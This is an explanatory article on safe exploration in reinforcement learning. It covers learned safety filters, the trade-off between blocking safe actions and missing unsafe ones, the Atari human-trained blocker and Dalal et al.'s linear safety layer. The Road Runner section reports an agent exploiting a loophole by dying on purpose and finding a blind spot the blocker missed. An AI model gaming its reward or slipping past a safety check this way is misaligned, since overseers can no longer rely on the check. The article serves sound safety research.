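# Safe Exploration with Continuous Actions: Learned Safety Models and the Cost of Blocking Safe Actions

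## Learning by trial without accidents, and the two errors of a blocker

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trying actions while avoiding unacceptable outcomes during learning as well as afterwards. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do from the consequences of its actions. The problem matters most in physical systems such as robots, vehicles and data-centre cooling plants, where a bad trial can break equipment or hurt someone.

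The learning program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent observes a state, such as the position and speed of a robot arm, and picks an action, such as a torque at each joint. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that measures how good the immediate result was. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward over time. The agent isn't told which actions are good, so it has to explore by trying different ones, including some that look worse than its current choice but may turn out to be better. Without exploration, it would keep using the first passable policy it found.

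### Why a penalty comes too late

One way to discourage dangerous exploration is to subtract a large number from the reward whenever something goes wrong, but the agent has to have accidents to learn from this penalty. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that an agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its environment will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. It usually needs more than one accident, because the penalty changes the policy through many small updates, which carry the bad result back to the earlier choices that led to it. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) notes that the agent must break its limits often enough for this to happen. The agent may also fail to retain what it learns. In two Atari games, Saunders and colleagues set the penalty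 higher than anything the agent could earn in the rest of a game, and the rate of catastrophes still did not appear to be heading for zero.

The alternative is a safety filter, which sits between the policy and the environment and passes, refuses or changes each proposed action before it takes effect. Engineers who know the hazards and the physics can write such a filter by hand. Otherwise, the filter needs a learned safety model, which is fitted to data and predicts whether an action will lead to a violation or how close it will come to one. A blocker is a filter that either accepts or refuses each action and replaces those it refuses. Saunders and colleagues trained their blocker to imitate a human overseer.

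### Limits on the average and limits at every step

The standard formalism for safety limits, the constrained Markov decision process, attaches a cost to each action alongside the reward. The agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping the expected total cost of a run within a limit. If each collision has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred meets the constraint exactly. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, objects that a policy can stay within such a limit and still produce short bursts of unsafe behaviour. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a strong guarantee that, with high probability, every policy run during learning has an expected cost under the limit, but any single run may still exceed it.

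The stricter kind of limit requires the cost of each action to stay at or below a fixed value, whatever happened before. Dalal and colleagues need this kind because a cooling plant must keep its temperatures below the threshold at all times. Learning under it is harder because the policy has to stay inside the safe region regardless of chance, and designers often use a filter to enforce the limit. Tomashevskiy's filter converts a limit on total cost into a limit on each step by dividing the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps. With a budget of 10 and 100 steps to go, each action is allowed a cost of 0.1. If the agent uses 6 in the first 50 steps, the allowance falls to 0.08. The filter lowers the allowance further in dense traffic. In four simulated driving tasks, this method cut the average collision rate from 8.2 to 0.7 per cent.

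Enforcing a safety limit at every step still requires looking beyond the next step. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not yet hit the wall but is certain to. If full braking reduces speed by one unit per unit of time, the highest speed from which the car can stop within a distance d is √(2d), which is 4 at a distance of 8 and 2 at a distance of 2. An action that takes the car above the limit for its distance from the wall is unsafe, even though the collision comes later.

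### Infinitely many actions

When an agent has only a few possible actions, filtering out the dangerous ones is fairly simple. A classifier scores each action, the filter removes the dangerous ones, and the agent chooses among the rest. Forces and velocities form a continuous action space, meaning that actions are described by real numbers and cannot all be listed. Dividing the range into steps does not help much, because ten settings for each of seven joints already make ten million combinations. A classifier can still judge any single action, but rejecting one is not enough, because the motors still need a command.

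Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort existing methods into three groups. Replacement substitutes an action unrelated to the proposed one. The substitute is either a random action from the safe set or the output of a fallback policy, a cautious behaviour such as braking that takes over when the filter refuses an action. Projection picks the nearest action that the model considers safe, and Dalal and colleagues use a learned linear model to reduce this to a short formula. Masking restricts the policy in advance so that it can propose only safe actions. Each method requires more from the safety model than the one before. A fallback policy needs one safe action per state, projection needs the edge of the safe set near the proposed action, and masking needs a usable description of the whole set. Krasowski and colleagues propose a form of continuous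 masking that describes the safe set as a box centred on the middle of the full action range, so the agent cannot take any safe action outside the box.

Some filters search by sampling instead. The one in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) samples control sequences that could follow the proposed action and intervenes if none of them is safe. The sample may miss safe sequences, but the guarantee limits how large a share they can be. If the filter intervenes after 225 draws, we can be 99 per cent confident that at most 5 per cent of the sequences it could have drawn were safe, though these could include a route through a gap.

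### False positives and false negatives

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines the perfect filter as one that outputs a safe action for any input action and leaves every safe action unchanged. A real filter can violate either condition.

| | The action is safe | The action is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **The filter passes it** | Correct | False negative, or miss |
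| **The filter refuses or changes it** | False positive | Correct |

Most learned safety models produce a score, and the filter refuses every action whose score is above a threshold. The threshold sets both error rates, so lowering it blocks more unsafe actions but also more safe ones. Reducing both errors at once requires a model that better separates safe and unsafe actions.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured the trade-off between the two errors in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal and the filter brakes the ball when it blocks a push. They set the filter's threshold using unsafe actions held out from training, so that the probability of missing a new unsafe action would not exceed a chosen limit. The figures below come from their reference classifier, which read the exact positions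 of the ball and the obstacle from the simulator.

| Misses allowed | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe actions refused | 5.0% | 9.2% | 16.3% | 25.9% | 37.7% | 49.6% | 60.0% |

Cutting the miss rate from 20 per cent to 2 per cent raises the share of safe actions blocked by about 21 percentage points. The next tenfold cut raises it by another 34. A better classifier might make fewer errors with the same information, but reducing its misses would still mean blocking more safe actions.

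Which error matters more depends on the application. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors with the system that pulls an F-16 out of a dive when it is about to hit the ground. If a lift stops needlessly, someone has to take the stairs, but if its doors fail to stop, they can crush a hand. The designers of the F-16 system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". This ranking makes sense if false alarms lead pilots to switch the system off and lose all its protection. A pilot told researchers during development that a single false pull-up would probably be enough for that to happen.

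A filter that edits actions breaks the second condition of the perfect filter whenever it alters a safe action, whether it changes a torque by a tenth of a per cent or slams on the brakes. The size of interventions therefore needs to be measured as well as their number, and Hobbs and colleagues list the two separately. In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) discuss a filter for racing miniature cars that smooths its output by penalising rapid changes of command. They reject the method for general use because it also alters quick commands that are safe. Their paper addresses chattering, in which a controller repeatedly heads for a boundary and the filter pushes it back. On a small drone, the resulting oscillation averaged 16.3 centimetres from peak to peak. A filter that minimised its corrections over ten steps instead of one reduced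 this to 3.6 centimetres.

### Where false positives come from

Some false positives are model errors. The model predicts a violation that would not have happened, perhaps because it treats a curved relationship as a straight line. Others come from a deliberate margin, which makes the filter intervene some distance before the true limit. Dalal and colleagues kept their simulated objects a little away from the walls, although touching distance was the real limit, because a moving object has inertia and needs room to turn. Filters with hard guarantees use a more thorough margin: they compute every state that an action could lead to under the worst disturbance allowed for, and approve the action only if all of those states are safe. Krasowski and colleagues explain that such a filter can therefore verify only some of the safe actions. False positives also occur when the model has no data on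 anything like the proposed action and the filter blocks it as a precaution, as in methods that start from a small region the user has declared safe and enlarge it with experience.

The distinction matters because the causes have different remedies. Better fitting reduces model error. Designers can shrink the margin, but this reduces protection, as when F-16 pilots select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. Missing data is harder to fix because the filter blocks the actions that would supply it. In practice the causes also overlap, because designers usually size the margin to cover the model error they expect.

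### What small error rates add up to

Suppose one in 1,000 proposed actions is unsafe, and a filter blocks 99 per cent of the unsafe actions and 5 per cent of the safe ones. Out of a million proposed actions, it blocks 990 of the 1,000 unsafe ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 safe ones, so 98 per cent of the actions it blocks are safe.

Overlooking this effect is the base-rate fallacy, which security engineers know well from software that detects network intruders. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 warning about it and finds that most detectors still have false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred, with rare exceptions at one in a thousand. The filter in the example would need a rate of roughly one in a thousand for even half of its refusals to be right.

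The share of refusals that are mistaken depends heavily on how often the agent proposes unsafe actions. In the maze data of Mootz and colleagues, which came from random pushes, 16.8 per cent of the actions were hazardous. At that rate, the filter in the example would be mistaken in only 20 per cent of its refusals. As an agent learns to avoid hazards, it proposes fewer unsafe actions, so the share of mistaken refusals rises even though the filter has not changed.

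Errors also accumulate over time. Suppose a filter refuses 2 per cent of safe actions, and a plan has 100 steps, all of them safe. If the errors are independent, the plan runs without interruption with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. For nine in ten such plans to run without interruption, the false positive rate would have to be near 0.1 per cent. Real errors are seldom independent and tend to cluster in particular states, so the filter leaves some plans untouched and makes others impossible, however often the agent tries them.

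Tomashevskiy derives an upper bound on the lost reward that grows in proportion to how often the filter intervenes and how much reward each intervention gives up, so frequent corrections can lose little reward if the substitute actions are nearly as good. However, the bound counts losses only at the steps where the filter acts, and a replaced action can also leave the agent in a worse state. Starting over wastes a lot of time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied robot arms that stop, reset and begin again after an alarm. Even with a detector that recognised every failing attempt at once, the needless resets would outweigh the time saved if false alarms interrupted more than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of successful attempts. The filter with a 2 per cent error rate per step would interrupt 87 per cent of them. The calculation measures the harm of a failure only in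 time and resets, so a failure that injures someone would justify many more false alarms.

If the threshold is low enough, the filter refuses every action the agent proposes. It then misses no unsafe actions, but the agent can only follow the fallback policy. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) calls the equivalent warning system, one that always warns, trivial and useless. A miss rate therefore means little without the false positive rate. Even the safety of refusing everything depends on the fallback. In the maze, braking brought the ball to rest with no later contact in all 2,500 trials that Mootz and colleagues checked. A car can usually stop too, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its fallback has to be something like a holding circle clear of the terrain. Refusing the pilot's commands is safe only while the aircraft can still reach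 such a circle.

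## A blocker trained on human interventions in Atari games

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tested whether a neural network could take over from a person who blocks a learning agent's dangerous actions. Their agents played Atari games, where each action is one of a few joystick moves rather than a continuous value. The team ran into two problems that also apply to continuous actions. The agent can find dangerous actions that the blocker fails to catch, and training a blocker can take a huge amount of human labour.

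### From a human overseer to a network

In this scheme, an action is catastrophic if the overseer considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car learning to drive may go too slowly, but it must not hit a pedestrian. The overseer sees each action the agent proposes before it reaches the game. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe one instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the reward. The software stores every state and proposed action, with a label for whether the overseer blocked the action.

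Two of the researchers did this for about 4.5 hours per game, with the game slowed down so they could keep up. They then paused the game and trained a convolutional neural network, a type suited to images, to predict the label from the screen and the proposed action. Once the network did well on labelled examples held out from training, it replaced the human as the blocker, and the agent played at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

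The researchers chose one kind of catastrophe for each game. In Pong, the agent must keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, although moving there is harmless in the ordinary game. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level, which usually happens when the Coyote catches it.

An overseer can prevent all of these accidents at the last moment without being good at the game. Other accidents have earlier causes. A player who loses a point in Pong may have made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames before, and by the end no single move can save the point. Evans gives the example of a truck speeding on a slippery road in *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a talk on the project. The experiment left out accidents of this kind.

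### Choosing the threshold and the substitute action

The network gives each action a score between 0 and 1. Saunders and colleagues start with a very low threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible. This blocks many safe actions, so they raise the threshold gradually until the agent can learn the task. In a shorter 2018 version of the paper, they add that they chose the threshold using the catastrophes they had collected, aiming to miss none of them.

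This rule selects the most cautious setting that still allows learning. It does not limit how many safe actions the blocker may block, and a blocker that rules out the best strategy will pass as long as the agent can learn a worse one. The rule also does not estimate how many new catastrophes the blocker will miss. Later filters use statistical methods to estimate this.

Two members of the team had already helped prove that a different rule never blocks the best action. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, assume an estimate of each action's long-run value that is always within some amount β of the true value. Their rule blocks an action only if its estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate. The best action always gets through, because errors can lower its estimate by at most β and raise another action's by at most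 β. Any other action that gets through is at most 4β worse than the best. The Atari blocker has no such guarantee, because it learns from yes-or-no labels and nobody knows a limit on its errors.

A blocked action also needs a substitute. The network could have learned substitutes from the human, but Saunders and colleagues used simpler rules. In Pong, the substitute was always "up". In Space Invaders, the blocker removed "fire" but kept the agent's movement. In Road Runner, the agent took a penalty and had to choose again. There, the blocker always allowed the action with the lowest risk score, so the agent had at least one option.

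These rules work because the list of actions is short. A robot arm has no equivalent of a fire button that a filter can remove. If the filter blocks a torque, the agent has infinitely many others to choose from and may propose one that is almost identical.

### Results in the three games

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the human and then the blocker in place, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000, which would still mean about 100 deaths in a million frames.

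The Pong blocker also worked for agents it had not seen in training. Saunders and colleagues tested it on agents with different network designs, one with a different learning algorithm, and one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every catastrophe without preventing any of these agents from mastering the game.

### What the blocker refused needlessly

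The paper does not report a false positive rate for any of the games. It provides indirect evidence by comparing the blocked agents with agents that were penalized for catastrophic actions but could still take them. The blocked agents improved faster and earned much more reward overall. However, the other agents' rewards included their penalties, and in Road Runner these agents sometimes got stuck in a policy where they died quickly and received large negative scores. The comparison therefore cannot show how much reward the blocked agents lost because the blocker rejected safe actions.

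In an earlier draft, which Evans reproduces in the talk, the blocked and penalised agents mastered Pong equally fast, but the blocked agent ended with a slightly lower score. The draft attributes the lower score to an "overly conservative" blocker that blocked some safe actions. The penalised agent caused hundreds of catastrophes on the way to its higher score, so in this case the false positives did little harm by comparison.

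The draft also plots the blocker's scores over a full game of Pong. The human had never let the paddle come within 20 units of the forbidden zone, so the network had no training examples from that close. There it correctly blocked every "down" move, but it also blocked most "up" moves, which take the paddle back to safety. Blocking "up" doesn't change the paddle's movement in Pong, because the substitute action is also "up", but the scheme still penalises the agent for a correct move. With a different substitute, the same error could have kept the paddle in the zone.

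Some of the blocker's needless refusals come from the human's labels. Evans suggests that overseers can leave a large safety margin by blocking well before an action is dangerous, which allows for human error and may give the network a simpler rule to learn. The network will then also block the safe actions within that margin, and researchers who check it against the human's labels will count those refusals as correct.

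The definition of a catastrophe can also rule out good play. In Space Invaders, a player can shoot a slit through a barrier and attack from behind it, but the rule against shooting barriers forbids this strategy. Saunders and colleagues saw no loss of performance, but their agent did not appear to use the strategy even when it was allowed to. The rule might have reduced the performance of a stronger agent that did use it.

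### Why the blocker has to stay

The penalised agents may never have stopped causing catastrophes because they choose actions partly at random. Another possible reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned as it trains on new data. Once an agent has learned to avoid an accident, its new experience no longer includes that accident, so training gradually overwrites what it learned until it tries the dangerous action again.

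Saunders and colleagues tested these explanations by counting how often a trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe with the blocker active. They switched off the agent's learning, its randomness, or both.

| Attempted catastrophes per game | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks actions at random, using its policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Agent always picks its most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

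Removing only the randomness raised the rate. Switching off learning lowered it in both rows, which strongly suggests forgetting. After the agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, had found the same relapses in toy problems. Their remedy is a second network that predicts how likely a catastrophe is and penalises the agent when one is near. This discourages dangerous actions but does not block them. The Atari blocker cannot forget because its training has ended, but the agent still can. The blocker therefore has to stay in place for as long as the agent keeps learning, and it continues to block some safe actions during that time.

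### How the agent found a blind spot

In Road Runner, an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it can earn more points than on the harder second level. Agents often discover this loophole and kill themselves on purpose. A perfect blocker would have closed it by preventing every death on the first level.

The first full version of the blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. This position looks different from the rest of the level, which is probably why the network failed to detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. In preliminary runs, agents had found other gaps in an earlier version.

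The agent could exploit the blocker's misses without knowing that the blocker existed. It tried actions partly at random, and when a fatal one got through and led to more points, ordinary learning made it more likely to repeat that action. A blocker's miss rate on held-out data can therefore be badly misleading, because those data come from early play, before the agent has learned which missed actions earn more points. The blocker had learned from 20,000 frames, about one for every 800 that the agent had played by the time it found the corner.

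Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames, then retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Wrong labels had caused much of the problem, but the researchers found them only because the agent had already died many times, and the retrained blocker still failed to prevent some deaths. The Pong blocker probably worked better, even against an agent trained to seek out the forbidden zone, because the rule it had to learn was so simple.

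### How much human labour a blocker needs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend on oversight with a short formula:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations, and the network needed 120 examples of catastrophes. Multiplying these gives a labelling time of 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The agent attempted catastrophes this often because it was a beginner that kept making the same mistake. After 200,000 frames, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations. If the team had started with an agent that attempted catastrophes this rarely, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of labelling around the clock, or 333 eight-hour working days. Even at 0.1 seconds per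 observation, which the paper treats as the limit of human speed, it would have taken two weeks without a break.

A blocker therefore takes longer to train when the agent is safer, and the blocking itself can add to the time. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. When the overseer stopped it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier to avoid further penalties and rarely went near the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting examples from all three barriers would have taken 70 hours. They avoided this by starting some games with the agent in the centre or on the right, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible with a robot.

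The blocker saved labour in the games it suited. According to the 2018 version, labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took four hours, while overseeing all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. These figures are consistent if each label covers four frames, and the agent did choose a new action only every fourth frame. In harder games, the dangers may not appear until much later. In Montezuma's Revenge, where walking off a ledge is fatal, agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and watching them would have taken a person at least a year.

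In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders concludes that when new situations appear late in training, either the human must watch throughout or the system must detect them and call the human back. The original paper suggests that such a detector could block any unfamiliar action and let a person judge it later. This would save labour, but the agent would have to wait for approval of every unfamiliar action, even safe ones.

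### Attempts to reduce the labour

In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019), the human watches a different kind of agent, a planner that uses a learned model of the environment. The model predicts the next state and reward after each action. The planner tries random sequences of actions in the model and carries out the first step of the best one. The human labels the planner's actions, and the blocker learns from those labels. Later, an ordinary learning agent takes over, starting from the planner's successful runs. The tests used two small grid worlds with four possible moves, so the actions were again discrete.

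Unlike the Atari paper, this one reports enough to calculate false positive rates. For one of the grids, an island surrounded by water, Prakash and colleagues give the blocker's accuracy, the share of its refusals that were correct, and the share of unsafe actions it caught. These figures imply that about half the test examples were unsafe, and they yield the approximate error rates below. "Model-free" means the labels came from an agent without a planner, as in the Atari experiment.

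| Steps labelled by the human | 500 | 750 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe actions refused, planner | 44% | 22% | 21% | 0% |
| Unsafe actions missed, planner | 0% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Safe actions refused, model-free | 81% | 88% | 39% | 28% |
| Unsafe actions missed, model-free | 2% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

With the planner, 1,000 labels produced a slightly better blocker than 2,000 labels without it, so the planner roughly halved the labelling needed. Prakash and colleagues think this is because the planner explores more randomly and gives the blocker a better mix of examples. They did not measure human hours. At the Pong overseer's speed, 1,000 labels would take about 13 minutes, so we can't tell from these grids whether a planner would save months of work in a larger environment.

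The planner also reduced accidents. In the island world, an agent with neither planner nor blocker had 188 catastrophes during training. Adding a blocker alone reduced this to 157, and adding both reduced it to 22. The blocker used with the planner had learned from 1,000 labels and missed nothing in the test set, so its test score again poorly predicted what it would miss in training.

*Look Before You Leap* (2021) extends the approach to continuous actions. Several networks learn to imitate the human's blocking decisions, and the system uses a learned model to simulate the consequences of an action before taking it. If the simulation ends in a catastrophe, the system blocks the action and plans a safe one instead. This allows it to catch accidents caused by actions many steps earlier, which the Atari experiment had excluded.

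By 2026, researchers had automated much of the human's role on real robot arms, but mainly to help the robot make progress. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cut human interventions by 57 per cent with a system that takes over when the robot's estimated progress stalls or reverses. It uses the trend over several steps because an arm often passes through unpromising positions while gripping or aligning an object, and reacting to each one would interrupt good attempts.

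Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested its successor, *UniIntervene++*, on five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. With a standard method in which a person corrects the robot during learning, the person intervened in 54 per cent of steps. The new system reduced this to 0.77 per cent and raised the average success rate from 84 to 90 per cent. A person still has to be ready to take over if the arm does something dangerous, so supervision time does not necessarily fall as much as the number of interventions.

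Lin and colleagues' system also regularly lets the robot work unaided for a short period, so that it doesn't keep taking over after the robot has learned the task. It lengthens these periods after repeated successes and shortens them if the arm strays too far or a safety problem occurs. A safety blocker cannot easily use such trials to test whether its blocks are needed, because it would have to let through actions it classifies as dangerous.

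## The safety layer: correcting continuous actions with a learned linear model

The Atari blocker's simple rules for replacing a forbidden move do not work for continuous actions. Dalal and colleagues instead calculate the replacement with a filter called the safety layer, which projects each unsafe action onto the nearest one that a learned linear model predicts is safe.

### Safety signals and the linear model

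The layer needs at least one safety signal, a measurable quantity that must stay below a fixed limit. The signals are temperatures and pressures in a data centre, or joint angles and torques in a robot. Reversing the sign of a distance that must stay above a minimum turns it into a signal of the same kind.

A signal carries more information than the yes-or-no labels of a human overseer. The Pong blocker needed examples of catastrophes, but a model of a signal can learn from harmless movements in the middle of a room how far a given push moves a robot, and can then use this near the walls. The model has the following form:

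next signal ≈ current signal + g(state) · action

Here g(state) is a list of gains, one for each component of the action. Each gain is how much the signal rises per unit of that component, and the dot means multiplying each gain by its component and adding the results. A small neural network computes the gains from the state, so they can vary with the state in complicated ways. Within any one state, however, the model is linear in the action, so doubling the action doubles its predicted effect. Real effects are often nearly linear over one short time step, because physical quantities tend to change smoothly.

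Dalal and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes per task in which the agent started at a random place and took random actions. They then trained the network to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and actual next signals. Ten hidden neurons were enough for every task. They finished this training before the agent began to learn, and continuing it afterwards brought no benefit.

The model predicts only one step ahead, so it doesn't matter who or what chose the recorded actions. This is useful in industry, where plants often have years of records produced by human operators and software whose decision rules are hard to describe. Methods that infer long-term consequences from records usually need to know those rules.

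The random episodes ended when time ran out or the agent broke a limit. Nothing protected the agent during this stage, so the method's record of zero violations covers only the period after data collection. A real plant would have to use records of normal operation, which are safer to collect but may be less varied.

### How the layer calculates a correction

Let c be the current signal, C its limit and p the proposed action. The layer looks for the action a that is closest to p among those the model considers safe:

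minimise ½‖a − p‖² subject to c + g·a ≤ C

If p already meets the constraint, the answer is p itself. Otherwise the answer lies exactly on the limit, because from any action inside the limit the layer could still move a little closer to p. To find it, we add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ:

½‖a − p‖² + λ(c + g·a − C)

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to a is zero, so a − p + λg = 0, which gives the corrected action:

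a = p − λg

Substituting this into c + g·a = C gives c + g·p − λ(g·g) = C, and therefore:

λ = (c + g·p − C) / (g·g)

The numerator is the model's prediction of how far p will exceed the limit. If it is negative, the layer sets λ to zero and the action passes unchanged. With several signals, the layer calculates a multiplier for each and applies only the correction with the largest multiplier. The procedure takes three lines of code.

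Suppose a signal is at 0.85 and its limit is 0.90. The gains g are (0.2, 0), and the policy proposes the action (0.5, 0.3). The model predicts a signal of 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.95, which is 0.05 above the limit. Since g·g is 0.04, the multiplier is 0.05 / 0.04 = 1.25. The first component of the action falls by 1.25 × 0.2 = 0.25, and the corrected action is (0.25, 0.3). The second component stays the same because it has no effect on the signal.

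Suppose the network's estimate of the first gain is wrong. If the true gain is 0.08, the proposed action would have raised the signal only to 0.89, which is safe, so the layer halved the action's first component unnecessarily. This is a false positive. If the true gain is 0.3, even the corrected action raises the signal to 0.925, which is a miss.

In this example, the correction is unnecessary for a true gain up to 0.1, too large between 0.1 and 0.2, and too small above 0.2. Even a slight underestimate of the gain leads to a violation, because the layer places every corrected action exactly on the limit. The limit in the formula therefore needs to be stricter than the real one.

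### Why the model is linear

Dalal and colleagues first tried a general neural network that took both the state and the action as inputs and predicted the signal directly. This network could represent curved effects, and it turned unsafe actions into safe ones. But because no simple formula gives the nearest safe action when the effects are curved, the layer had to search for it by gradient descent. It changed the action in small steps to reduce a combination of the distance from the proposed action and a penalty for exceeding each limit.

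The researchers rejected this version for four reasons. The search takes computing time every time the agent acts. Some components of the action affect the signal much more than others, so a step size that suits one component can make the search unstable in another. The search may also stop at an action that is better than its neighbours but not the nearest safe one. The designer also has to tune a penalty weight for every limit. The linear model avoids these problems, but its answer is only the best one according to the model.

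Computing time is now a weaker objection. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built a filter similar to the rejected version. Their filter takes up to 20 gradient steps per action. It took five times as long as an unfiltered policy to produce a command, compared with 1.6 times for the linear layer, but it could still issue 400 commands a second.

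After training, agents with this filter broke their limits in fewer than 1 per cent of steps in at least five of six tasks, far less often than agents with the linear layer. Much of the improvement came from also training the policy to respect the limits. With the gradient steps alone, a simulated four-legged robot exceeded its speed limit in 39 per cent of steps, compared with 13 per cent with the linear layer.

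### The Ball and Spaceship tasks

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer in two kinds of simulated task. In Ball, the agent steers a ball towards a target by setting the ball's velocity, along a line of length 1 or inside a cube with sides of length 1. The target jumps to a new random place every two seconds. The reward is highest when the ball is exactly on the target and falls to zero at a distance of about 0.32.

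In Spaceship, the agent fires thrusters to reach a fixed target in a corridor between two parallel walls or in a diamond-shaped arena. It earns 1,000 points for arriving and nothing before that. In both kinds of task, the episode ends immediately if the agent breaks a limit.

The researchers tested three versions of DDPG, a standard learning algorithm for continuous actions: on its own, with a penalty for going near a boundary, and with the safety layer. For the penalised version, they tried six widths of penalty zone and kept the best for each task. They ran each version 10 times, each with a different random seed.

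The agent never broke a limit in any run of any task with the safety layer. With penalties, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation at every width, and no width was best for all four tasks. The researchers counted violations in an evaluation episode after each training episode.

The safety layer also made learning faster. In Ball, DDPG with penalties did better than plain DDPG, but the agent with the safety layer learned much faster than both and earned the most reward. In Spaceship, only the agent with the layer learned the task, and DDPG with penalties got highly negative scores.

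Part of this advantage comes from the rule that ends an episode at the boundary. An unprotected spaceship often hits a wall before finding the target, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from. The layer keeps the episode going until the ship reaches the target by chance. The advantage would be smaller in a task where the agent could continue after a violation.

The tasks also suit a linear model unusually well. A ball's next position is its current position plus its velocity multiplied by the elapsed time, apart from a little damping, so the action's effect is nearly linear. Thrust has a similarly simple effect on a spaceship, and the walls are flat. These experiments therefore show what the layer can do when its main approximation is nearly correct.

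A video of the corridor task shows the layer making fewer corrections as the agent learns to avoid the walls, but the layer may still be needed after training. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated quadrotor that trained with a different projection layer and had to stay below a ceiling. When the researchers switched the layer off, the quadrotor crossed the ceiling in every test episode, because its policy had learned to do the task with the layer correcting its actions. Training with projection can also cause other learning problems.

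### What the margin removed

In Ball, the real boundaries are at 0 and 1, but the layer is designed to keep the ball between 0.1 and 0.9. This margin removes 20 per cent of the line. In the cube it removes 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent of the volume, because it applies in all three dimensions. The corridor has a smaller margin of 0.05 beside each wall, which removes 10 per cent of the width.

A margin this large could make a task much harder, but the effect would hardly show in Ball. The targets always appear between 0.2 and 0.8 in each dimension, so none lies in the removed part. A straight route between targets also stays in this central region, at least 0.1 from the margin, so the ball could have reached every target even if the layer had blocked every safe action in the outer half of the cube.

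Placing targets throughout the cube would have made a fairer test, though the loss of reward would still have been modest. With a target in the far corner, the ball could have got only as close as (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), where it would earn 70 per cent of the maximum reward. But a robot that has to dock with a charger or place a part against a wall would fail completely if a margin kept it a few centimetres away.

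In the worked example above, the model correctly predicted that the proposed action would raise the signal to 0.95. But the layer's limit includes a margin, and if the true boundary is at 1.0, the action would not have caused an accident. Dalal and colleagues don't report how many actions the layer changed or how many of those changes were necessary.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, explain that safety filters with fixed, cautious limits can make a car brake too early and give way too often at junctions without traffic lights. Their filter becomes stricter when the driving policy is uncertain, so it interferes less with decisions that are probably sound.

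### Inertia and limits on the action

The model predicts only one step ahead, and its formula leaves out momentum. When the action is zero, it predicts that the signal will not change. This is correct for the ball, whose action is its velocity, but a spaceship keeps drifting when its engines are off. The gains can depend on the ship's velocity, but they have no effect when the thrust they multiply is zero.

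As a result, the layer reacts late. A ship coasting towards a wall may get no correction until it is almost at the edge of the margin. Once it has crossed the edge, the formula gives the reverse thrust needed to bring it back in a single step. Thrust moves a ship very little in one step, so the engines may not be powerful enough to supply it.

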